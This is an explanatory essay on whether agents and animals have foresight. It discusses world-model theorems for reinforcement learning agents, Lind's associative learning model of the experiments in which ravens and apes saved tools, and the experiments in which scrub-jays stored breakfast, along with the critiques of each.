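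In all of these systems, though, an engineer decided that the agent should make predictions and usually chose which ones. An agent with ten thousand general value functions has no prediction about C if none of them is about C.

### A model that nobody trained to predict

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, tried to get an agent to develop a world model without training it to predict. They pointed out that brains evolved under pressure to survive and were not directly trained to minimise prediction errors. So prediction might also appear in an artificial agent as a side effect of doing well at something else.

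Freeman and colleagues' method, observational dropout, withholds the observation from the agent on some time steps. The policy then has to act on the output of another network, which is trained to help the agent earn reward. In the maze, the agent might see the fork but nothing after its turn. If its next action should depend on whether it is at A or B, it will earn more reward when the network's output differs between the two. Reward alone can therefore push the network towards predicting. Freeman and colleagues found that a world model did emerge to fill in the missing observations, and that it could help the agent learn key skills for its environment.

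This result is good evidence that a model doesn't need an explicit training target. It is weaker evidence that models arise unprompted, because Freeman and colleagues supplied a separate network and made the policy depend on it. The network's output also replaces the agent's current observation, so it is closer to an estimate of the present than of the future. If several observations in a row are missing, the network has to run on its own output, which is effectively a rollout.

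Later researchers have dropped the separate network and looked for models inside ordinary policies, and some have searched for planning in model-free networks. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats implicit world models as a separate category, for systems that have no simulator but hold knowledge of the environment in their learned representations. Theorists have also asked whether some agents must acquire such a model regardless of their design.

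### The theorem about general agents

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from constant interaction with it, without explicit internal representations. By contrast, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) claim to prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also released the work, with Alexis Bellot as a fourth author, as *General agents contain world models* (2025).

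The theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where transition probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state in full and that its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

The agent receives a goal as an input and no reward. The goal is a sequence of subgoals, each to be reached immediately, on the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer.

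For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.2, it must succeed at least 80% as often as an ideal agent. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities whose error stays within some bound, and they show how to calculate one from the agent's choices.

The maze needs two changes to fit these assumptions. After reaching C or D, the agent goes back to S, and the floor at the fork is now slippery, so a left turn leads to A only 70% of the time and to B otherwise. An experimenter who can watch the agent but can't look inside it wants to find out this probability. She gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

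- Turn left now. Then, in ten further left turns at the fork, arrive at A at most k times.
- Turn right now. Then, in ten further left turns at the fork, arrive at A more than k times.

The agent can't influence how often it slips, so its only real decision is which alternative to go for, and its first turn reveals the answer. The experimenter repeats the question with different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k arrivals | Chance of more than k arrivals | Best first turn |
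|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left when k reaches 7. This is the median number of arrivals in ten tries, and dividing it by ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The published algorithm first subtracts 0.5 from k, which gives 0.65. The experimenter can reconstruct the whole transition table by asking the same kind of question about every state, action and outcome.

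An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its competence limits how far off it can be. The error of the estimate P̂ satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten tries has depth 21, since each try has two subgoals and the first turn adds one more. For a perfect agent at the slippery fork, the error is at most 0.145 with ten tries and at most 0.0145 with a thousand. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an ideal one would also give an error of at most 0.0145 if it kept up that rate for goals with 10,000 tries. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have precise information about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. However, an agent that can pursue only goals of limited depth may never have learned about rare transitions, because the error can be large compared with their very small probabilities.

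Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough bound on the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Such an agent's goals are all to be in one of certain states on the next step, so it needs to know which action gives it the best chance, but not how good that chance is. If left and right are equally likely to lead to a goal state, either choice is optimal, whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.9.

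The theorem doesn't cover the original maze agent either, even though the food is two steps away. That agent has only one goal, and it needs only "go left" to reach the food. Many of the best-known reinforcement learning agents have also trained on one task at a time, so the theorem applies less to them than its title suggests.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simpler set of questions, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

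| Goal-depth setting | Average error, 500 training steps | Average error, 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, and the average error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, roughly in line with the theorem. For agents with little training, deeper questions barely improved accuracy, probably because the method was recovering the agents' own estimates, including their mistakes.

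However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned an explicit world model and used it to plan its actions. The extraction method had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour alone, even when an agent breaks the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't test whether an agent without an explicit model would acquire one.

### Whether a recoverable model is a representation

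In the maze example, the number 0.7 first appears when the experimenter works it out by comparing the agent's first turns across many separate goals. Each turn settles only one comparison. An agent that was only a lookup table, listing the best action for every history and goal, would also satisfy the theorem. The experimenter could recover 0.7 from it, but no entry in the table would represent the chance of reaching A.

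No real agent could work this way. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so the table would soon be too large to store. A network that handles all those goals with limited memory probably does contain something more like a model. But this argument relies on the network's size, which the theorem makes no assumptions about.

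Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves a policy encodes a world model, but doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. They claim that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, and they decline to make "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows. In a different debate, over whether reasoning requires a world model, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the information a system has from the computation it performs. Someone who thinks foresight requires simulation can accept the whole theorem, because it is about information and their claim is about computation.

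The objection that behaviour can't reveal internal structure is older than the theorem. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, an essay on what it would take to prove that a system has the internal structure of an agent, gives "zero credit" to results that establish only behavioural equivalence. Its examples are coherence theorems, which show that certain agents behave as if they were maximising expected utility, and the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system.

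Richens and colleagues answer part of this objection well. They too are unimpressed by the good regulator theorem, because its "model" can be a rule that gives the same action in every state. "As if" theorems can be used to attribute beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem, however, shows that the true transition probabilities can be recovered from the agent's policy. A random policy doesn't contain this information, so the agent must have got it from somewhere. The result still doesn't identify an internal state that stands for a future event, which the objection requires. What makes a state about the future is a separate question.

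Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. This requires δ to be below a half, because otherwise an agent could flip a coin between the two alternatives and reveal nothing. He also shows that the goals in the proof need only two alternative sequences each, so the agent doesn't have to be as general as Richens and colleagues assumed.

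But his proof makes the agent look less impressive. In partially observed environments, the optimal policy he uses moves at random after its first action, and what he calls "reasoning" happens only at that first step, where the agent only has to work out which alternative is more likely. It can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. Two changes might also remove the result. If the goals mention only what the agent observes, it may need no knowledge of the underlying world. If slow success counts for less than quick success, moving at random may no longer be optimal. The second change matters because most reinforcement learning agents discount later rewards.

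However, the first move does depend on what is likely to happen over many later steps. On the view that learned prediction is enough, this dependence is what matters, even though the remaining moves are mindless.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether real agents meet the theorem's standard of competence. It proves a result about agents whose action depends only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will fail more often than that on some deep enough goal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it undermines the idea that increasing the depth will yield an ever more accurate model.

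Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on what happens after a left turn at the fork, its choices determine an accurate estimate for that turn, even if the agent is completely wrong about a corridor it never uses. This is a more realistic picture of what an agent might have learned. But the procedure checks the agent's choices against the true probability, so experimenters can use it to confirm that an agent has a transition right only if they already know that probability.

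Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the theorem to partially observed environments in which the experimenter can restart the agent and query it again. The recovered model predicts the agent's future observations rather than the hidden states behind them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) deals with agents that have only their own past trajectory, so whatever they have learned about the world must be in their memory rather than their input. The information is then inside the agent, but it could still be scattered through the memory in a form that no other part of the agent uses as a prediction.

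## The view that associations can explain planning-like behaviour

A raven picks up a stone, waits a quarter of an hour, and then uses the stone to get food out of a box. On the third of the four views, it is premature to conclude that the raven took the stone because it expected to need it. The raven may have taken it only because doing so had led to food before, with no information about when or where the stone would next be useful. Associative learning could produce this behaviour by strengthening links between the stone, the act of taking it and the food.

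An engineer can check an agent's code for a search algorithm, but researchers who study ravens have to infer what a bird has learned from its behaviour, as Richens and colleagues did with their artificial agents. These researchers usually have only a few dozen choices per animal to work from. The zoologist Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested whether a simple learning rule would produce the choices that apes and ravens made in two well-known planning studies.

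### Apes that save tools

Both studies descend from an experiment that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed but nobody carried out at the time. Köhler had watched chimpanzees stack boxes to reach a hanging banana, but the boxes and the banana were always in view together. Kabadayi (2017) recounts in *Planning and inhibition in corvids* that Köhler proposed a harder test in 1922. A hungry ape would spend time in a room with boxes but no food, and later enter a second room with food hanging from the ceiling but no boxes. If the ape began to bring boxes along, it would be preparing for a problem it couldn't yet see.

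More than 80 years later, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tried something similar with bonobos and orangutans in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to Scientific American, they first trained five apes of each species to get fruit out of an apparatus with a tool. In one task the ape inserted a tube, and in the other it used a hook to reach a bottle. Each ape had at least 11 practice trials with the tube or five with the hook.

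In the test, the researchers blocked access to the apparatus and gave the ape two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*. They then led the ape into a waiting room and removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later they let it back in, and it could get the fruit if it had brought a suitable tool.

Six apes had 16 trials each in the first experiment. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports an average of 7 successes, ranging from 2 to 15. An ape picking one tool at random would choose a suitable one on a quarter of trials, or 4 in total, so the group did better than chance but at least one ape did not. The second experiment extended the delay to 14 hours. Dokana, an orangutan, succeeded on 7 of 11 trials, and Kuno, a bonobo, on 8 of 12. In the third experiment, the apes succeeded even though they could not see the apparatus when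 they selected a hook.

Mulcahy and Call designed the fourth experiment to rule out association. An ape that came back with the right tool now found a reward waiting and didn't have to use the tool. If the apes had merely learned that the tool goes with food, they should have kept bringing it. Two of the four apes never did, and the other two seldom did. Mulcahy and Call took the contrast with the third experiment as evidence of genuine planning. However, planning doesn't easily explain the result either, because an ape that had worked out that bringing the tool back led to food should also have brought it.

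### Ravens that save stones and tokens

Some corvids, the family that includes ravens and jays, had already shown signs of planning when they stored food, but critics suspected that this was a specialised instinct. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore tested ravens on tool use and bartering, which are unrelated to storing food. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild.

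The study used five hand-raised ravens, four in each task. For the tool task, the birds had five trials in which they learned that a stone of a certain size opened an apparatus containing a reward. They could also find out that other objects, which later served as distractors, didn't open it. For the bartering task, they had 35 trials of giving a person a bottle cap, which served as a token, in exchange for food.

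Before testing began, the ravens saw the baited apparatus when they had no stone, or met an experimenter who asked for a token when they had none. An hour later, in a different place, they chose from a tray that held the useful object and three distractors. In the first experiment, the apparatus or the bartering experimenter appeared 15 minutes later. In later experiments, the delay was extended to 17 hours, a small piece of food was added to the tray, or the birds could use the object almost immediately.

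| Experiment | Delay | Food on the tray | Chance level | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 25% | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 25% | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 20% | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 4 | Very short | Yes | 20% | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens also used most of the objects they chose. One bird invented a way to open the apparatus without the stone, so the researchers excluded her from the later tool tests. In the third experiment, whenever a raven did not choose the stone or token, it took the food on the tray. The food was attractive, because the ravens took it on every control trial in which the tray held no stone or token.

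Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens make decisions about futures beyond what they can currently see, hear or smell, and that they plan as well as apes do. The ravens scored far above chance, but this is weak evidence of planning because the stone and the token were the only objects on the tray that had ever earned them a large reward.

### A value for the response and a value for the object

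Lind's model contains two kinds of memory. One stores a response value, v, for making a particular response to a particular stimulus, such as taking a stone when it is in view. The other stores a stimulus value, w, for the stimulus itself. Suppose the animal perceives stimulus S, makes response B and then meets stimulus S′. It updates both values:

v(S→B) ← v(S→B) + α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B) ]

w(S) ← w(S) + α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S) ]

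Here u is the inborn value of a stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a stone, and α is the learning rate. The animal then chooses among its possible responses, with a higher probability for those with higher values:

Pr(S→B) = exp(βv(S→B)) / Σ exp(βv(S→B′))

The sum is over all available responses B′. When β is 0, the animal chooses at random, and when β is large, it nearly always chooses the response with the highest value.

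The second memory makes conditioned reinforcement possible, in which a neutral stimulus that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. In Lind's example, a rabbit that has often heard a click just before getting food will learn to do things that produce only the click. In the same way, a stone can become rewarding because it leads to an apparatus that leads to food.

Two practice trials in the tool task show how value moves backwards from the food. In each trial, the bird sees the stone, takes it, encounters the apparatus, uses the stone and gets the food. With Lind's settings, the learning rate is 0.2, the food is worth 6, and each response value starts at 1. The stimulus values start at 0, and the calculation ignores the small penalty that Lind attached to each response.

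On the first trial, taking the stone leads to the apparatus, which has no value yet. The value of taking it therefore falls:

1 + 0.2 × (0 − 1) = 0.8

Using the stone then leads to food. The value of using it rises from 1 to 2, and the apparatus acquires a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to an apparatus worth 1.2, so the value of taking it goes up:

0.8 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.88

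The stone also acquires some value of its own, 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24.

| | Taking the stone (v) | Stone (w) | Using the stone (v) | Apparatus (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After trial 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| After trial 2 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 2.16 |

On the third trial, the value of taking the stone passes its starting point and reaches 1.14. It reaches 3.15 after eight trials, the minimum Lind gives for the ravens' tool training. If the bird has also picked up a distractor five times without reward, the value of that response has dropped from 1 to 0.33. With β at 1, as in Lind's simulations, the bird is now about 17 times as likely to take the stone as that distractor, even though it hasn't yet experienced a delay.

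The same arithmetic can produce behaviour that looks like self-control. After 35 rewarded trials with the token, the value of taking it is 5.98. Lind set the reward from the small piece of food at 2, so the value of taking the food can't rise above 2. A bird that follows this rule will usually take the token instead of the food, without weighing a present pleasure against a future one.

The long delays are also weaker evidence of planning than they seem, because the values in Lind's model are long-term memories that don't fade while the bird waits. Similarly, a dog that has learned to put toys in a basket for a treat still knows how to do it the next day, without having to plan overnight.

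### Five hundred simulated animals

Lind ran 500 simulated subjects through about as many training and test trials as the real animals had. All the simulations used the same learning parameters, and no subject started with a preference for the useful object.

The simulated animals chose useful objects much more often than distractors. The apes' performance rose over the first two experiments and fell in the third, when the hook replaced the tube, and the simulation reproduced this pattern. It also reproduced the ravens' higher scores. According to Lind, the ravens scored higher because they had more practice and had learned in advance that the distractors were useless. This explanation does not require a difference in intelligence, which is an advantage of modelling the training in detail.

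To find out which part of the model produced its results, Lind ran it again without w. In this version, the value of taking the stone depends only on the inborn value of what comes next. The apparatus isn't food, so each practice trial lowers the value of taking the stone, from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 and on towards zero, while the small piece of food gives an immediate reward. Simulated ravens without w therefore took the food more and more often, and the simpler model failed to match either study. Researchers who rule out only this version don't have grounds to reject associative learning in general.

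But the full model also made several inaccurate predictions. It underestimated how often the ravens chose the stone, possibly because hand-raised ravens know a lot about objects and people, whereas the simulated birds started with no such knowledge. It also predicted that ravens in the bartering task would almost never take the small piece of food, but the real birds took it on 15 of 56 trials. The model has no discount factor, so a token that brings a reward in 15 minutes need not be worth less than one that brings it now. Adding a discount factor might improve the fit.

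Lind's simulation fit the apes' fourth experiment worst. He counts 2 trials out of 16 on which an ape returned with the right tool, and the simulated apes did so more often. He argues that the link between tool and reward was unclear to the apes because the reward came long after they picked up the tool, and that a larger penalty for useless responses would bring the simulation closer to the data. Both points are reasonable, but a penalty chosen after seeing the result is a weak defence. The experiment's designers also intended it as the test of association. With so few trials, and two apes that never attempted the task, it is weak evidence for either side.

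The good fits should be treated with caution for other reasons too. Kabadayi and Osvath didn't measure how much more the ravens liked the large reward, so the values of 6 and 2 are guesses. The figure of five unrewarded experiences with distractors is also a guess. Lind treated the apes' test as a forced choice of one object from four, but according to Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, the apes could collect any number of objects, so an ape that took everything would have returned with the right tool.

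A more basic gap is that the simulated animals never have to save anything. They can only take an object, use it, take food or do nothing. The real apes had to carry the tool to another room and bring it back, and the ravens hid their stones and tokens during the wait, apparently for the first time with these objects. Lind assumes the animals already had the everyday skills they needed. Perhaps ravens hide anything they value, but the simulation doesn't test this, even though hiding the objects is the part of the behaviour that looks most like preparation.

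### The rival to foresight is reinforcement learning

Lind's rule for w is the temporal-difference rule that the maze agent used to learn its values, with the discount factor set to 1. His u corresponds to the reward, his w to the value estimate, and his v to the value of an action. His choice rule is also common in reinforcement learning. The simulated raven is thus a model-free agent, and the stone acquires value for it in the same way as the left turn at the fork did for the maze agent.

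Animal researchers offer associative learning as an alternative explanation to foresight, and engineers use the same kind of algorithm to build model-free agents. If a model-free agent saved tools in a virtual world, its success alone would not be evidence of anything beyond associative learning, because its builders designed it to learn that way.

The two sides can also agree on everything in the simulation and still disagree about whether to call it foresight. Lind says that his model can't simulate outcomes, travel mentally in time or reorganise information internally, so anyone who thinks foresight requires simulation will conclude that the simulated raven has none. If learned prediction is enough, the raven's value of 5.98 for taking the token qualifies, because it estimates a future reward. That estimate contains very little information, though, with nothing about a person, a quarter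 of an hour or food.

Lind opens his paper with a comparison to artificial intelligence that is only partly right. He calls it a paradox that associative models play video games at human level and beat masters at Go, chess and shogi, while animal researchers dismiss associative learning as too simple to explain flexible behaviour. The video-game agent he cites fits his description, because it learns action values and doesn't search. But the Go program he cites and AlphaZero, his chess and shogi example, both search through possible continuations before they move. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, also searches, and it won far fewer games of Go when Hamrick and colleagues switched off its search.

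These programs combine learned values with lookahead, so their victories can't show what learned values achieve alone. This doesn't affect Lind's simulations, which are judged by how well they match the animals' behaviour, but it does weaken his suggestion that formal models favour the associative side. He contrasts associative models, which a researcher can simulate and reject, with "verbal" theories of higher cognition, which are harder to test. Yet a planning agent like MuZero is just as formal as Lind's model, and a researcher could put it through the same tests. Lind has shown that planning is unnecessary to explain most of the results, but he compared his model only with a weaker associative one, so he hasn't shown that association explains them better than planning does.

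### The dispute over the ravens

When the raven study appeared, the psychologist Jonathan Redshaw told Scientific American that the results implied flexible planning may have evolved at least twice, in lineages that split around 320 million years ago. Later in 2017, he published a critique of the study with Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf. Lind counts the critique among the work that attributes the ravens' behaviour to associative learning, and presents his simulations as support for it.

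Kabadayi and Osvath had tried to rule out this interpretation in advance, partly by pointing to first trials. All the ravens chose the useful object the first time they faced each task, and in six of eight cases they went on to use it. Kabadayi and Osvath say this rules out habit formation. It does rule out habits formed during the test, but the birds had already learned about the stone and the token in training. Lind's model also predicts good choices on first trials, because of the 17-to-1 preference.

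A better argument is that the ravens' choices depended on the delay. They chose the token about 73% of the time in the third experiment, when they had to wait 15 minutes to use it, and 100% of the time in the fourth, when they could use it almost at once. If the token were simply attractive in itself, they should have chosen it equally often in both. Kabadayi and Osvath infer that the birds took into account how far off the reward was.

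Lind replies that an object's learned value isn't fixed. In the experiments with a delay, the ravens could get a reward only every second time they chose the right object, whereas in the fourth experiment they could get one every time. The fourth experiment also came last, after the birds had earned many more rewards. These are good reasons to expect the object's value to rise, but the faster payoff can't explain why every raven chose correctly on its first trial of the fourth experiment, before it had experienced that payoff. The overnight trials, which came between the two experiments, may have raised the object's value enough. Alternatively, the apparatus or the experimenter may have acted as a cue, since the ravens walked past one or the other on the way to the tray. The delay result is therefore evidence against a fixed attraction to the token, but not against learned values in general.

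The argument from self-control is weaker. Kabadayi writes that it is hard to explain why an animal passes up immediate food unless it has some sort of representation of the future. Lind's simulated ravens pass up immediate food because the token's learned value is higher. One could call that value a representation of the future, but then the associative model has one too, and self-control doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

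*Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) answered the critics. According to Lind, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no predisposition. Lind points out that his model satisfies this definition, because the food is absent when the simulated raven chooses and nothing in the model predisposes it towards stones. Those who believe ravens plan can either accept that the model plans too, which would mean planning doesn't require lookahead, or add a condition about what happens inside the animal. The raven experiments couldn't test such a condition because they observed only behaviour. Kabadayi accepts something close to this in his thesis, where he says the similarity between ravens and apes is behavioural and the mechanisms need more study.

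The best evidence against a purely associative account may be an experiment in which chimpanzees failed a planning task. In 2008, Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck trained chimpanzees to exchange a particular object for food and confirmed that the chimpanzees understood its use. When the exchange was an hour away, the chimpanzees didn't collect the object. Osvath and Persson argue that if learned attraction to the object were the whole explanation, the chimpanzees should have taken it anyway.

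This is a serious problem for any account on which rewarded objects simply become attractive. But it is also a problem for the claim that chimpanzees plan flexibly, since they had succeeded with tools in the same study. Osvath and Persson suggest that the chimpanzees may have lacked a cue that usually went with bartering, because no person was present when they could collect the objects. In Osvath and Persson's partial replication, two chimpanzees and two orangutans managed the delayed exchange both when a person offered a tray and when nobody was present. With so few animals, the difference from the earlier study could have many causes, including these apes' everyday experience of trading with people.

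### Choosing between objects that have all been useful

The ravens' tray had a weakness as a test of planning, because only one object on it had ever earned them a large reward. A better test would offer several objects that have all been useful and make the right choice depend on the upcoming task. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. Their team included Taylor and Suddendorf, two critics of the raven study.

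The crows first learned a sequence in which they saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. In the test, the tool they needed depended on which apparatus they saw. The crows chose the right tool over tools that had been useful for other tasks and over a less valuable piece of food.

Lind's model as it stands can't explain how a crow chooses a tool to suit the apparatus it saw five minutes earlier, if the only stimulus at the moment of choice is the object itself. Taking each tool would then have a single learned value, so the crow should prefer the same tool every time. An associative theorist can repair the model by letting the stimulus include a memory of the apparatus. Taking the hook would then have a high value after the crow had seen the hook apparatus and a low value after it had seen the other one. The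 crow would still be following learned values and would not need to predict what will happen in ten minutes.

This repair is legitimate, and reinforcement learning engineers do the same thing whenever they give an agent a memory. But it requires the animal to learn a separate value for each combination of apparatus and tool, so the associative account predicts that the animal will do badly with a combination it has never practised. A crow that knows how each apparatus works, and can combine that knowledge with what it has just seen, might choose correctly the first time.

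## The view that foresight requires thinking about time

On the view that foresight requires thinking about time, a creature with foresight must predict what follows from a situation and also think of the predicted event as one that hasn't happened yet. A crow that chose the right tool for a combination it had never practised would have worked out something new about tools, but it might not know that the task lay ahead of it.

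In the maze agent's transition model, one row links A to C, and the link is the same whether the agent is about to reach C or has just left it. Similarly, a person can know that thunder follows lightning without knowing whether a storm is coming or has passed. When the agent uses that row at the fork, it gets a description of C, but it is unclear whether anything inside the agent marks C as still to come.

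### Mental time travel and the spoon test

Much of the case for this view comes from research on human memory. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished semantic memory, which is memory for general facts (such as that milk goes sour), from episodic memory, which is memory for events in one's own life (such as the morning one poured sour milk into one's coffee). *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) defines mental time travel to include both reconstructing past experiences and imagining oneself in possible future ones.

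Remembering the past and imagining the future seem to fail together. Davies and Clayton describe Clive Wearing, a musician who lost almost all use of his hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, to a viral infection. He can hold a conversation, play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets events within seconds and can't imagine his own future. Other patients with similar damage have both deficits, and brain scans of healthy people show the same patterns of activity when they remember the past and imagine the future. Wearing still has most of his general knowledge of how things usually go, so that knowledge is apparently not enough for imagining one's own future.

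Tulving thought that only humans travel mentally in time, and in 2005 he proposed a test that doesn't depend on language. He took it from an Estonian children's story about a girl who dreams of a birthday party with chocolate pudding. Only guests who have brought a spoon can eat it, and she hasn't brought one. The next night she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. She has no use for a spoon in her bedroom, so she has most likely taken it for the party she imagines. To pass the spoon test, an animal must likewise get what it needs for an occasion at another time and place. The experiments in which apes and ravens saved tools are versions of this test, although those animals had practised with the tools and the girl knew the party only from a dream.

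The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued in 1997 that mental time travel evolved mainly because it helped people prepare for the future. On their account, people recombine parts of their memories into scenarios that have never occurred, and then act on them. They also named the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, the claim that animals other than humans cannot act for a need they don't currently feel. A person who has just eaten a large meal will still buy food for tomorrow. A squirrel also stores nuts when it is full, but a young squirrel does so before its first winter, so the behaviour looks like instinct.

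Experiments in which apes save tools don't test this hypothesis, because an ape that takes a tool for getting fruit presumably wants fruit already. In 2006, William Roberts and Mariam Naqshbandi tested it with a choice that affected how thirsty the animal would be later. They offered two squirrel monkeys one date or four, removed their water, and returned it sooner if the monkey took one date. Both monkeys gradually came to choose the single date, although they weren't thirsty when they chose. Rats given a similar choice with raisins didn't change their preference. The monkeys also needed many trials, so they may have learned the value of each choice from the thirst that followed it.

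### Jays that store breakfast

In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published an experiment that avoided this long training. Eight western scrub-jays spent some mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and others in one where they got none. In the evenings they ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. After three mornings in each compartment, the birds unexpectedly received whole pine nuts one evening, along with places to store them in both compartments. They stored about three times as many in the compartment where they had gone hungry.

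In a second experiment, the jays got breakfast in both compartments, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When they could store both foods, they put peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment, Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* reported. Clayton told Live Science that the birds had "a sophisticated concept of past, present and future". National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* also concluded that jays share the human ability to travel mentally in time.

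The design rules out present hunger as a simple explanation, because a jay was equally hungry wherever it put the nuts. But it doesn't show that the jays acted against their present appetite, since they may have wanted pine nuts that evening too. Another 2007 experiment, by Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Clayton, addressed this using specific satiety, the tendency of an animal that has eaten its fill of one food to prefer another. Some of the jays ate one food before storing and a different food before they recovered their stores. At first they stored the food they currently preferred. On later trials they stored more of the food they had just filled up on, which they would want at recovery. A study by Lucy Cheke and Clayton later reported a similar result in Eurasian jays, which had two different future appetites to provide for.

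Later results were less favourable. Researchers who repeated the breakfast experiments with six Canada jays didn't get the same result. In 2021 Piero Amodio, Clayton and colleagues tested whether Eurasian jays were planning or had a habit of storing food wherever it had been scarce. The jays spread their stores about evenly, which fitted neither explanation.

*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) suggests that six Canada jays may have been too few. In its simulations of 28 experiments on food-storing birds, groups as small as the real ones reproduced the significance level of the main statistical tests only about half the time. Groups ten times as large did so 85% to 90% of the time. This is a reasonable defence of the original result, but it also makes that result less secure, because if experiments of this size detect a real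 effect only about half the time, a long run of successes may mean that some failures went unpublished.

### Giving an artificial agent changing needs

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis can't be tested on MuZero or Dreamer as they stand, because each has a fixed reward function. A won game of Go or a diamond in Minecraft earns the same reward whenever the agent gets it, so the agent has no future need that differs from its present one. An agent that could take the test would need internal drives that rise and fall. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin described one way to build this into reinforcement learning. The agent has internal variables, such as its level of blood sugar, with an ideal value for each, and its reward is the amount by which an outcome brings them closer to the ideal:

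r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Here H is the agent's internal state and D is its distance from the ideal.

A simpler version will do for the maze. Suppose food is worth 10 times the agent's hunger when it eats. In the evening its hunger is 0.1, and by morning it will be 1. The agent can carry food into a room that will be empty in the morning, at a cost of 2. The morning counts as one step away, and the discount is 0.9. If the agent judges the food by its present hunger, storing it is a mistake:

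0.9 × 10 × 0.1 − 2 = −1.1

If it uses its predicted hunger instead, storing is clearly worthwhile:

0.9 × 10 × 1 − 2 = 7

An agent whose world model predicted where it would be the next morning, but not how hungry it would be, would leave the food behind. It would fail in the way the hypothesis says animals fail, even though it had simulated the next morning. If its world model also predicted hunger, the agent could pass, possibly on its first opportunity. But a model-free agent could also pass after many evenings of practice, because the morning's reward would gradually raise the value of storing food. A fair test would therefore let the agent experience both kinds of morning without letting it store food, as in the breakfast experiments, and then count only its first chance to store it.

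Brea and colleagues have come close to running this test. Their simulated jays have separate hunger variables for different foods, and eating one food reduces some kinds of hunger more than others. The main model is model-free, with an added memory for what the bird has stored, where and how long ago. Two rules change a bird's tendency to store a food in a particular place:

- While a place is available, its learned attraction slowly increases for whatever foods the bird is hungry for.
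- When the bird looks for its stores, the attraction increases if it finds good food and decreases if the food has gone or rotted.

The first rule is enough to produce the breakfast result, without the simulated jay ever predicting the next morning. The jay is hungry in the compartment without breakfast, so that compartment becomes more attractive for storing food. In the peanut compartment, it has just eaten peanuts and is mainly hungry for kibble, so it learns to store kibble there.

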